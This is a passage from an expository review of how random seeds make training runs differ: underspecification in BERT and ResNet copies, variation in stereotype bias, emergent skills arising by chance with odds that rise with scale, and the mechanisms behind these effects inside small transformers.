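D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used design, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test of 50,000 photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points on a test of that size at this accuracy. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

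Pixelation gave the largest spread among the results listed for this model. The standard deviation was 0.8 points on images with altered contrast, 0.7 with motion blur and 0.3 with altered brightness. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict accuracy on any of the corrupted ones, so picking the run with the highest ordinary score would not reliably have given the most robust model.

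They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger classifier that had already trained on a much bigger set of images. These copies were more accurate on every kind of corrupted image, and their spread on pixelated images was only 0.8 points. On images with altered contrast, though, their spread was 1.9 points, against 0.8 for the smaller model. Using more data and a bigger model changed which images produced the variation but did not remove it.

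### Repeating the pretraining

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned all of their BERT models from the same pretrained weights, and suspected that new pretraining runs would increase the variation. D'Amour and colleagues checked by pretraining a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuning each result 20 times. The 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI, and the rank correlation between that score and accuracy on HANS was only 0.07. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected accuracy on HANS. From the variance ratio they report, about a sixth of the variation lay between pretraining runs and the rest between fine-tunings of the same pretrained model, but five pretraining runs are too few for a precise estimate.

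Accuracy on one test of shortcuts was also a poor predictor of accuracy on another. The researchers compared HANS with other tests, which made changes such as adding spelling mistakes or irrelevant phrases to sentences. The correlations between tests were mostly weak unless the tests examined the same weakness. A model that resists one shortcut may therefore still rely on others.

Pretraining seeds also changed how strongly the models reflected social stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues tested the five pretrained models, without fine-tuning, on StereoSet, a benchmark that checks whether a model prefers sensible completions of a text and whether it prefers stereotyped ones. Their overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, design and training data.

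Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They pretrained 25 copies of BERT with different starting weights and data orders, then trained systems on top of them to work out what a pronoun refers to. On a test of 720 sentences about 60 occupations, accuracy was consistent across pretraining seeds, at 62.6% with a margin of 1.2 points.

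They also measured whether each system linked an occupation more readily to "she" or "he", and correlated that preference with the share of women in the occupation according to US statistics. A correlation of 0 means the system's preferences do not follow real employment patterns, and 1 means they follow them exactly. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed.

A correlation calculated from 60 occupations is noisy, so some of this range would appear even if the 25 pretrained models were equally biased. To check, Sellam and colleagues trained five pronoun systems on each pretrained model. They found that training these systems contributed to the variation, but the pretraining seed also made a large contribution.

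Differences between seeds matter when researchers try to reduce bias. Sellam and colleagues continued pretraining each model on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, but the treated models ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, overlapping the range for the untreated ones. Someone comparing one treated model with an untreated one from a different seed could have concluded that the treatment made the bias worse.

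They therefore recommend a statistical test that resamples both the seeds and the test questions. Pretraining on the altered text from the start lowered the correlation by 0.064 more than this treatment did. That difference looked significant when they resampled only the seeds (p = 0.005), but not when they also resampled the occupations (p = 0.132).

### Tests that researchers built to expose shortcuts

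Researchers wrote HANS to catch models that use shortcuts, and they corrupted the photographs to cause errors. A sceptic could say that nearly any model will fail if someone searches hard enough for its weak points, and that the failures reveal little about ordinary use.

A test that is too hard would explain a low average but not a wide spread. All 100 BERT models failed on the passive sentences in HANS, as we would expect if those were too hard for them. But on subject-object swaps, some models scored 0% and others 66%, so the models must already have differed. Juneja and colleagues also found their groups using the loss on ordinary examples, and only then used HANS to interpret them.

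The changes are more natural in ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. Across the 50 ResNet-50 models, the standard deviation was about twice as large on ObjectNet as on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of objects, and across the 30 larger models it was about five times as large. D'Amour and colleagues found that the spread on ordinary photographs was consistent with randomly scattered errors, and Jordan later found the same. On ObjectNet, the spread was clearly larger than such errors would produce.

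In a medical example, researchers fine-tuned ten models to detect eye disease caused by diabetes, changing only the random starting weights for fine-tuning. The models' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test, and the smaller number of images from that camera did not fully explain the difference. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities on the familiar cameras but differed considerably in reliability on the new one, so the choice between them would matter to a clinic using that camera.

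The sceptic is still right that the effect can be small. The 50 models' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points on ObjectNet, compared with 2.4 on pixelated images. HANS, where scores ranged over 66 points, consists entirely of one kind of difficult sentence, so a user would encounter the difference between two models much less often in ordinary use.

### Evidence from generative models

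Nearly all the language results above come from BERT, which learns to fill in missing words, and mostly from versions fine-tuned on a narrow task. Today's assistants are built from models that learn to predict the next token, usually from far more text. A larger and more varied training set should leave fewer inputs on which different solutions give different answers, and the RoBERTa result suggests that longer pretraining can help even when the later task is the same. So the gaps between today's assistants may not be as large as those on HANS.

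The basic pattern appears in generative models. The eight runs in *Physics of Language Models* have uneven benchmark scores, and *From Parallels to Divergence* occasionally finds wide gaps between seeds. The typical gap in the grammar results is much smaller than the gaps on HANS, although three seeds usually give a much narrower range than 100 would.

The stable results in PolyPythias are consistent with the argument, because van der Wal and colleagues used standard benchmarks, where models can score alike due to underspecification. For their comparison, Kishino and colleagues used text from the same collection as the training data, where the argument also predicts close agreement. A stricter test would use many seeds and questions that all depend on the same narrow ability, as the experiments on grammatical rules with 80 seeds do (discussed below).

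Post-training may resemble the BERT experiments more closely than pretraining does. Developers take one pretrained model and train it further on a smaller set of examples. Those examples may not determine how the model behaves in cases they don't cover, and finished models from separate runs can differ in which requests they refuse.

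## The case that a skill arrives by chance, with odds that rise with scale

Some skills seem to appear suddenly as language models grow, with the small models in a family scoring close to zero on a test and a larger one doing well. Researchers call these skills emergent, and a common explanation is that a model can learn them only once it reaches a certain size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, later retitled *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that chance plays a large part. At a given size, some training runs acquire the skill and others do not, and the proportion that do changes with scale. A developer who trains one model of each size sees the skill appear suddenly, but training two hundred of each would show the share of successes rising. If that is right, one run per size is a poor guide to such skills, even where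 it is a good guide to loss and to scores on broad tests.

### Successes and failures as a mixture

Suppose that a researcher trains many models of N parameters that differ only in their seeds, and gives each a score s on a test of one skill. Zhao and colleagues treat the scores as a mixture of successful runs and failed runs. In symbols,

P_N(s) = p(N) · S_N(s) + (1 − p(N)) · F_N(s)

where P_N(s) is the distribution of scores over all the runs, S_N(s) is the distribution over the successful ones, and F_N(s) is the distribution over the failures. The success probability p(N) is the share of runs that acquire the skill. A larger model can do better on average because p(N) is higher, because the successful runs score higher, or both.

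The mean score is

mean(N) = p(N) · μ_S(N) + (1 − p(N)) · μ_F(N)

where μ_S and μ_F are the average scores of the two groups. If successful runs average 95% and failed runs 5%, the mean rises from 41% to 59% as p(N) goes from 0.4 to 0.6. The most common score, which statisticians call the mode, lies in whichever group has the higher peak. With two equally narrow groups it jumps from about 5% to about 95% as p(N) passes one half, although nothing abrupt has happened to the odds. If the successful runs are spread three times as widely as the failures, their peak is lower and the mode doesn't jump until p(N) reaches 0.75.

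A single run is more likely to fall in the larger group, so a curve drawn through one run per size tends to follow the mode. Scores vary most across runs when the odds are even. In this example, the standard deviation is 45 points at p(N) = 0.5. The standard deviation was never much above 2 points on the tests listed earlier for the ten 7B models that Madaan and colleagues trained.

### Adding and counting beyond the training lengths

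Measuring the whole distribution takes hundreds of training runs per model size, so Zhao and colleagues began by training small transformers, the network design behind today's language models, on two artificial tasks. In both tasks, they trained the models on short sequences and then tested them on longer ones.

The addition problems label each digit with its position and ask for the answer in reverse, with the units digit first. For 34 + 28, the input is "a0, 3, a1, 4, +, a0, 2, a1, 8" and the correct output is "a1, 2, a0, 6". Earlier researchers had found that these two changes help transformers add numbers 10 to 15 digits longer than any in their training data. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, where an answer counted only if every token was right. The researchers varied the width of a six-layer network from one to twelve attention heads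 (components that gather information from earlier tokens), and separately varied the depth of an eight-head network from one to twelve layers. They did 200 runs at each size.

All of the smallest models failed. At many larger sizes, the 200 runs split into a group with very low scores and a group with very high ones, and at the largest sizes most runs were in the high group. The test had 64,000 problems, so sampling error was at most 0.2 points and can't have produced the split. The most common score rose sharply at one size. The mean score, the share of runs that got more than 20% of the problems right, and the average score of those runs all rose more gradually, except that the share of successful runs rose abruptly between two layers and three.

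In the counting task, a model receives two numbers and must write out every number from the first to the second, so "5, 9" should lead to "5, 6, 7, 8, 9". The models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60, with 250 runs per size. The scores again formed two groups at many sizes, but size had a less regular effect. Adding layers raised the share of successful runs, defined for this task as those scoring above 50%. Widening a four-layer network lowered that share over part of the range and then raised it. The average over all runs therefore fell and recovered, even though the successful runs scored higher with each increase in width. The failing group disappeared at the greatest widths and depths.

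Larger language models also do worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and on many of those tasks even larger models do better again. Zhao and colleagues give counting as a small example of this pattern. They show that falling odds can produce it, but they did not repeat runs of large models on those tasks, so the cause in large models may be different.

In an earlier workshop version, Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024) reported that depth changes the odds of success while width improves the scores of successful runs. The later experiments don't support such a clear division, because width also changed the odds in both tasks.

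### One run per size

The counting runs also show what a researcher would see after training a single model of each size. Zhao and colleagues ranked their seeds by two measures that the makers of BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, had devised to tell sudden improvement from steady improvement. For scores y_1, y_2 and so on, in order of model size,

breakthroughness = I / √( median of (y_(i+1) − y_i)² )

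linearity = I / √( mean of (y_(i+1) − y_i)² )

where I is the gap between the highest and the lowest score, with a minus sign if the highest comes at a smaller size than the lowest. Five models that score 2%, 5%, 8%, 95% and 98% have a breakthroughness of 32 and a linearity of 2.2. Five that score 2%, 26%, 50%, 74% and 98% get 4 on both.

Seed 93 had the highest breakthroughness and seed 205 the highest linearity, although the two series of models shared their data and settings. Seed 93's curve jumped where one model was in the failing group and the next larger model was in the successful group. Using the same seed at every size does not remove the role of chance, because the starting weights a seed produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another.

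When one model is trained at each size, the chance of seeing a clean jump from failure to success depends on the odds of success at each size. If those odds are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at five increasing sizes, the chance that the two smallest models fail and the other three succeed is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 19.8%. The table gives the chance of each kind of series.

| What the five models show | Share of series |
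|---|---|
| One jump, between the first and second size | 8.5% |
| One jump, between the second and third size | 19.8% |
| One jump, between the third and fourth size | 19.8% |
| One jump, between the fourth and fifth size | 8.5% |
| Success at every size, or failure at every size | 1.9% |
| The skill appears at one size and is missing at a larger one | 41.4% |

About 57% of the series show a single clean jump, even though the probability of having the skill rises by 0.2 at each step. If two laboratories each trained their own series and each found a clean jump, the jumps would occur at different model sizes 71% of the time. In 41% of the series, a larger model lacks a skill that a smaller one has, and a researcher might well blame a faulty run and retrain the larger model.

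Averaging over many runs removes the illusion. If successful runs score 95% and failed runs score 5%, the mean scores at the five sizes rise in a straight line: 14%, 32%, 50%, 68% and 86%. Seeing that line takes many runs, because at even odds the share of successes has a standard error of 16 percentage points with ten runs and 3.5 points with 200.

### The smallest size at which any run succeeds

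The odds of success do not rise gradually at the smallest sizes. In the addition task, no run succeeded with one or two layers, or with a single attention head. A group of highly successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two heads, rather than slowly separating from the rest as all the runs improved a little with each increase in size.

To measure the change, Zhao and colleagues calculated how far the scores at each size were from those at the largest size. With equal numbers of runs at both sizes, one can sort each set from worst to best and compute

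W2 = √( mean of (x_i − z_i)² )

where x_i and z_i are the i-th lowest scores in the two sets. This is the Wasserstein-2 distance. For example, if 90% of the largest models score 100% and the rest score zero, a size at which every run fails is about 95 points away and a size at which half succeed is about 63 points away. In the addition runs the distance dropped sharply where the successful group first appeared, and more slowly at the larger size where the most common score jumped.

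Zhao and colleagues call the size at which successes first appear the minimum capacity for the task. As in the older account of emergence, a model must reach a certain size before it can learn the skill. But at that size it may still be more likely to fail than to succeed, and training only one model at each size would usually lead to an overestimate of the threshold.

In the counting task, one-layer networks of every width failed on the longer sequences. All of them were almost perfect at the lengths they were trained on, so no one could have told from their ordinary test scores that they were too shallow.

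The threshold is approximate. If none of 200 runs succeeds, the success probability could still be as high as 1.5%. The sizes tested were also far apart, since going from one head to two doubles the width of the network. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that training directly on an emergent task can produce the skill in a smaller model, so some small models may fail from too little training on the task rather than too little capacity.

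### Two rules for forming questions

In a third experiment, the failing runs also learned a rule, but the wrong one. The models had to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this example right by moving the first auxiliary verb in the sentence (the linear rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule, which English follows). But for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

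All the questions in the training data fitted both rules. The only hints came from other training sentences, which the model had to copy. Some had a clause embedded in the middle, like "the unicorn who doesn't sing", and pushed the model toward the hierarchical rule. Others had a simpler structure and pushed it toward the linear one. The test used only sentences on which the rules disagree, so a model that always applied the hierarchical rule scored 100% and one that always applied the linear rule scored 0%. Both kinds of model would score about 100% on ordinary test questions, so this is a clear case of underspecification.

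Zhao and colleagues trained 80 models from scratch for each combination of network depth and training mixture. When 10% of the copied sentences encouraged the hierarchical rule, some models scored 0% and others between 80% and 100%. Both groups also appeared at 90%, and even at 100%, where none of the copied sentences favoured the linear rule.

The average score in this experiment rose abruptly, from near 0% to 80%, once the share of hierarchical sentences reached 10%, so the probability of success can change quickly. In the addition runs, this probability changed smoothly with model size above the minimum, but the mixture formula doesn't require that. The training data may have a more abrupt effect than the number of parameters.

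Depth had a different effect, making the models more consistent but not always more accurate. With 90% hierarchical sentences, the three-layer models clustered around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. Most of the six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

### Multiple-choice answers in Qwen models

To see whether runs also split in ordinary language models, Zhao and colleagues used two openly released Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer, which produces next-token probabilities, to random values. Then they continued pretraining the whole network on a mixture of English news and practice questions for MMLU, the exam benchmark, and varied the share of questions. For each mixture, they made 80 such copies of the smaller model but, because of the cost, only 20 of the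 larger one.

To do well on MMLU, a model needs knowledge and reasoning, and it must also answer in the required format. Zhao and colleagues attribute the sudden improvements on MMLU to the format. That agrees with the jump Madaan and colleagues saw in their 13-billion-parameter model's score on the lettered version of the test.

The copies fell into separate groups on MMLU, but the distribution of their losses on the training text had a single smooth, nearly symmetric peak across 80 seeds. As with the rare skills discussed earlier, choosing the right answer letter probably affects too few tokens to show up in the overall loss.

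### Whether pass/fail scoring creates the groups

Scoring can make smooth progress look like a jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most reported cases of emergence arose in this way. Suppose that a model's loss per token falls smoothly with its size N as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability that it gets a single token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), which also rises smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and counts only when all of them are right, and if errors on different tokens are independent, then

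accuracy(N) ≈ [ exp(−(N/c)^α) ]^L

As the probability of getting each token right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, accuracy on five-token answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. A plot of accuracy against model size therefore has a sharp bend that a plot of the per-token probability lacks.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two arithmetic tasks. Pass/fail scoring showed a sudden jump in performance as the models got larger, but when they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on the pass/fail measure. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice.

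Zhao and colleagues' claim that the other 8% of cases remain emergent goes further than the evidence supports. Those cases were scored with other methods, but that alone doesn't show that they would still look emergent under a smoother one.

The same distortion could create two groups among runs of one size. If a task had 40-token answers scored by exact match, and the runs' error rates per token were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 100%, about 36% of the runs would score above 90%, about 31% would score below 10%, and the remaining third would fall in between. The addition test, which uses 40-digit numbers and exact matching, is open to this objection.

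Zhao and colleagues therefore scored the runs again without a pass mark. For addition and counting they took the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct token in an answer, and averaged it over the test:

minprob = (1/n) · Σ_x min_i P(x_i | earlier tokens)

where x runs over the n test answers and x_i is the i-th token of an answer. They chose the lowest probability because a long answer may contain only one mistake, which an average over all its tokens would hide. They made a similar calculation with the highest loss. The addition runs still formed two groups on these measures. The evidence from counting was weaker. In the setting with the clearest split, two-layer networks, about a quarter of the runs failed, and on the loss measure they formed a broad hump instead of a tight cluster.

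For question formation and MMLU, they used the loss on the test and again found more than one group. They checked this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution of the observed scores and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the true distribution had a single peak, and for the MMLU runs it was below 0.001.

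Switching to loss even revealed groups that accuracy had hidden, especially among weak models trained on 5% MMLU data. This can happen because models with the same accuracy can have very different losses. On a test with four options, a model that spreads its probability evenly scores 25% and has a loss of 1.39 nats per question. A model that always puts 97% on an arbitrary letter and 1% on each of the others also scores 25%, but its loss is 3.46 nats.

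The dip test can show that the runs do not form a single group, but not how many groups there are or why they exist. The MMLU losses clustered irregularly, so a simple division into successes and failures probably leaves something out. With only 20 runs per mixture, the pattern in the 1.5B model is much less certain than the one in the smaller model.

The metric argument and the chance argument can both be right, for different tasks. Both explain an apparent jump in ability by a quantity that changes smoothly with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this quantity is per-token accuracy, so a second run of the same size should score about the same as the first. Zhao and colleagues argue that it is the probability that a run learns the skill, so a second run may score completely differently. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations only by repeating runs, but most published examples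 of emergence come from single runs.

It is hard to tell from studies of many different models whether a skill arrives by chance, because a success probability that rises with scale also produces a smooth curve on average. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports that four BIG-Bench tasks previously labelled emergent follow smooth S-shaped curves when many public models are pooled. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar analysis of leaderboard scores, with 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, in which no benchmark showed a sharp transition. Testing whether luck is involved would require checking whether models of about the same size lie close to the curve or bunch above and below it. Even then, bunching could have other causes, because public models differ in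 their data and training recipes.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises a different difficulty. It finds that checkpoints start to improve on MMLU and on C-Eval, another exam benchmark, once their pretraining loss falls below a certain level. The improvement is still abrupt when the score is the probability of the correct answer. But loss alone doesn't explain the Qwen copies, whose training losses formed one group while their MMLU results formed several. The threshold may hold on average, with individual runs improving at higher or lower losses.

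### How far the results reach

The Qwen experiment is the closest to an ordinary language model, but its copies were not pretrained separately. They all inherited the same weights except in the last layers, so they presumably started with much the same knowledge and had to relearn how to turn it into an answer. The experiment therefore shows that a model can fail by chance to relearn an answer format. Complete pretraining runs might fail less often, because they have far more text to learn from, or more often, because they differ from the first step. The training text also probably had a much higher share of exam questions than ordinary web text does.

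The other three tasks use small networks and artificial data, and their tests require something the training data only partly cover. Because the tasks were deliberately designed this way, the results provide little evidence of how common such splits are among the skills people care about. They are consistent with Jordan's finding that seeds matter little on data like the training data and more on data that differ from it.

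Some evidence comes from separate pretraining runs of Pythia language models. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested ten runs at each of five sizes on continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. Some runs of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. The researchers counted a run as successful if it got a single prompt right. This is a narrow test, though they report consistent results with larger sets of prompts. Ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a success probability as low as 74%.

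*Below the Noise Floor* (2026) reports two groups of outcomes in a different setting, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model learns to imitate a larger one from about 700 examples. It has only three to six runs per configuration, enough to show that runs can fall into different groups but too few to estimate the odds of each.

A run that lacks a skill at the end of training may just need to train for longer. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same skill appeared at different points in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports results for six model sizes with three seeds each. The step at which a model learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, but all the models learned the easy tasks early and the hard ones late. The order in which skills arrive therefore seems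 to depend much less on chance than the timing does. Because the timing varies, the success probability depends on the length of training as well as on N, and a skill that half the runs lack at one point might be nearly universal later.

Scores on broad benchmarks vary little between runs, which also limits how many skills can be a matter of chance at any one model size. Suppose a test covers 50 separate skills, each accounting for 2% of the questions, and each run has an independent 50% chance of acquiring each skill. The total score would then have a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the chance were 99% for every skill, the standard deviation would still be 1.4 points, nearly seven times the 0.21 that Madaan and colleagues measured on HellaSwag. So a 7B model's chance of acquiring almost any skill that HellaSwag tests must be very close to 0 or 1.

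## What makes one run learn a skill and another miss it

Changing the random seed can make a run fail to learn a skill, and a developer who knew what differed inside the network might be able to watch for it. Researchers have found two explanations in small models. Some skills require the model to learn which earlier words to attend to, and runs learn this at different times or never. For other skills, two rules fit the training data equally well, and different runs learn different rules.

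### When the skill appears

Baherwani and colleagues looked for when models learn skills, using ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes. In their repetition task, a model reads the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and passes if it gives 9 the highest probability of any next token. They count a run as having learned the skill if its final checkpoint passes, and define the point of emergence as the earliest training step at which the model passes.

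The researchers used binary search to estimate when each run learned the skill. They tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run, moved to the half where the change had to be, and repeated this until they had two neighbouring checkpoints, one that failed and one that passed. This works only if a run keeps the skill once it has it, which they report checking. Most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and they took the midpoint of the final pair, so an estimate can be off by about 500 steps, or a billion tokens.

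Only some of the smaller models passed the test described earlier, while all ten runs passed at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. But when the researchers tried several copying prompts on the 410-million-parameter models, only seven of the ten runs got every one right.

The probability of the correct token stayed very small until the skill emerged, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, so pass/fail scoring did not create the jump. Because those checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart, the rise could still be gradual on a finer scale.

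### Learning where to look

A transformer's attention heads carry information forward from earlier tokens. For each token i, a head gives a weight s_ij to every token j up to and including i. The weights add up to 1, and the head passes on the weighted average

output_i = Σ_j s_ij · v_j

where v_j is a list of numbers that the head computes from token j. The weights for all pairs of tokens make up the head's attention pattern. In the repetition task, one head learned to look at the previous token and another learned a copying pattern, and the model needed both. Before the jump, the two heads had spread their attention almost evenly.

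To test whether this change produced the skill, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint before the jump and the first one after it. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded every head's attention weights s_ij. Then they ran it through the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's weights with the recorded ones and leaving everything else unchanged, including the v_j. They repeated this for each head and ranked the heads by how much the replacement raised the probability of the correct token. They left out heads whose only change was to attend more to the first token of the text, a pattern that is common in transformers and hard to interpret.

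Replacing the patterns of the top 16 heads together restored most of the skill in the earlier checkpoint, and replacing fewer restored less. The result was similar on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out who receives something in a sentence about two people. In one example of the third task, a head gave much of its attention to "John" before the jump and most of its attention to "Mary", the correct answer, afterward.

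Just before the jump, then, the model could already do the rest of the task once it had the right attention patterns. But those patterns came from a checkpoint that had already solved the same prompt, so they encoded the location of the answer. Finding that location is most of the problem in a copying task, but may not be in arithmetic or a long argument. Both checkpoints also came from the same successful run, so comparing them shows what changes when a model learns a skill but only suggests what a failed run lacks.

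### A task with a known attention pattern

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also created a task that has one. Each example has 16 random bits followed by 16 more that the model must predict. Each output bit depends on three of the input bits, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The output is A·x mod 2, where x is the input and A is a 16 × 16 matrix of zeros and ones with three ones in each row. A stays the same throughout a run, so learning the task means finding the right three positions for each output bit.

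Suppose a model must learn to tell whether the sum of three particular bits out of 16 is odd or even. Knowing two of the bits doesn't help it predict the answer, because the third is equally likely to make the sum odd or even. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16, and the loss gives little guidance until the model is close to the right choice.

In a one-layer transformer with eight attention heads, the loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped suddenly each time the model learned one row of the table. In one run, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to attending to the correct positions for a single row. Runs with different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times.

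In this example, two runs can have the same loss but different skills. A model that can't predict an output bit has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on it. Two runs that have each learned eight of the 16 rows therefore have the same average loss on the output, about 0.35 nats. If the order of learning were completely random, they would have only about four of those rows in common.

When the researchers raised the attention scores at the correct positions, the flat periods disappeared and the model learned the task almost at once. In a harder version, where each output depended on eight input bits, a model without this help had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps, while a model with it finished in under 1,000. The difficulty was therefore in learning which positions to attend to.

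The search gets harder as the number of possibilities grows. With eight input bits, the models learned the task however many bits each output depended on. With 16, they struggled when each output depended on about half the bits. With 32, they almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight positions out of 16 and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32.

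Adding attention heads consistently lowered the final loss. The researchers suggest that each head searches independently, so more heads make it more likely that one will find the pattern. If each head has a chance q of finding it during a run, the chance that at least one of H heads does is

1 − (1 − q)^H

If q is 5%, that probability is 34% for eight heads and 56% for 16. This could explain why larger models are more likely to acquire a skill. But larger Pythia models have more layers as well as more heads, and adding layers either made no difference on this task or made the results much worse.

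### Two rules that fit the same data

A run can also miss a skill because it has learned something else that works equally well in training. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied this in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, using the question-forming task described earlier, where a model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's. They also had models change sentences from past to present tense. "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" should become "My zebra behind the peacocks smiles", but a model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun rather than the subject will write "smile". In training, the two nouns are always both singular or both plural, so either rule gives the right answer.

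Qin and colleagues trained 50 models from different seeds on each version of the training data. All the models were perfect on familiar sentences, but their behaviour on unfamiliar ones depended heavily on whether the training data included center-embedded sentences, which have a clause between the subject and its verb. Without such sentences, none of the 50 question-forming models learned the correct rule. When all the sentences that the models had to copy were center-embedded, the models strongly favoured the correct rule. Their explanation is that the interrupting clause can be of any length, so a model that relies on nearby words predicts the verb badly, and tracking the sentence's structure is more efficient.

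In the tense task, the change was more gradual. When 5% of the training sentences were center-embedded, most runs scored below chance on unfamiliar sentences like the one about the zebra. At 50%, most runs used the correct rule on both kinds of sentence.

With a mixture of sentences favouring different rules, the outcome depended on the seed, and some runs never settled. Qin and colleagues tested each model every 2,000 steps and measured how much its accuracy on unfamiliar sentences moved:

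TV = (1/T) · Σ_t | Acc_t − Acc_(t−1) |

where T is the number of checkpoints and Acc_t is the accuracy at checkpoint t. A run of 300,000 steps has 150 of these checkpoints. If its accuracy rises once from 0% to 100% and stays there, its TV is about 0.7 points. If it swings by 20 points between every pair of checkpoints, its TV is 20 points.

In the question-forming task, every stable run ended at either 100% or 0%, whatever the mixture. Scores in the other runs swung back and forth, although training loss and accuracy on familiar sentences were steady. The final score of an unstable run is not very informative, because it might have been very different 2,000 steps earlier. Scores formed two clear groups only when Qin and colleagues left out the unstable runs. So some of the in-between scores in experiments on chance may come from models that had not settled on either rule when training stopped.

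The variety of the training sentences also affected how much the result depended on the seed. Qin and colleagues kept the number of center-embedded sentences at 50,000 and varied the number of grammatical structures in them. With fewer than five structures, the models were stable but applied the correct rule only to structures they had seen. Between five and 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the runs reliably settled on the correct rule.

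More training would probably help less here than in the repetition task. A model that can't continue a repeated sequence keeps making errors on its training text, and correcting those errors pushes it toward the skill. But a model that has learned the wrong rule for questions makes almost no errors in training, so training does little to change it. Such a model can still change, however. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models switched to the correct rule long after mastering the familiar sentences.

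### The same skill in different layers

Runs can also differ internally while having the same abilities. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models handle ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". For each pair of sentences, they measured the distance between the model's internal representations of the ambiguous word, then tested how well these distances matched people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. Distances in the main 14-million-parameter model explained about 15% of the variation in the ratings, and those in the 410-million-parameter model explained about 52%.

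In nine 14-million-parameter runs with different seeds, performance at interpreting ambiguous words rose sharply at similar checkpoints, although the final scores varied. Attention from the ambiguous word to the word that clarifies it changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000. But the head that attended most strongly to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in roughly half the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

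In the main model, Rivière and Trott found that disabling the two layer-3 heads they had identified hurt performance more than disabling two other heads in the same layer. They did not repeat that test on the other seeds, so for those runs the only evidence is where the heads attended. They describe the runs as seeing the same tokens in the same order, but van der Wal and colleagues, who trained the models, say that the seed also changed the make-up of the batches. Either the starting weights or the data could therefore have determined which layer the heads appeared in.

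If a pattern can form in several places in a model, a run has several chances to learn it, so runs can learn the skill reliably even when its location varies by chance. Researchers tracking when the skill forms would then have to monitor every attention head, because the head that mattered for it in one run may do something else in the next.

Internal structure does not always vary this much. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-million-parameter model four times, with different starting weights and data orders. It mapped tokens by how each of the model's 16 attention heads promotes or suppresses them. The maps looked very similar across the four runs and developed in similar ways. The model has only two layers, though, so a function has fewer places to form than in a larger model.

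### How a tiny change early in training grows

Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight early in training sent two copies of a network to different solutions, which helps explain how a seed can have such large effects. After this sensitive period, the networks could withstand ordinary training noise, but larger disturbances still separated them. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a disturbance of size 10⁻⁷ early in training also left a substantial loss barrier between two networks, like those between some of the BERT copies.

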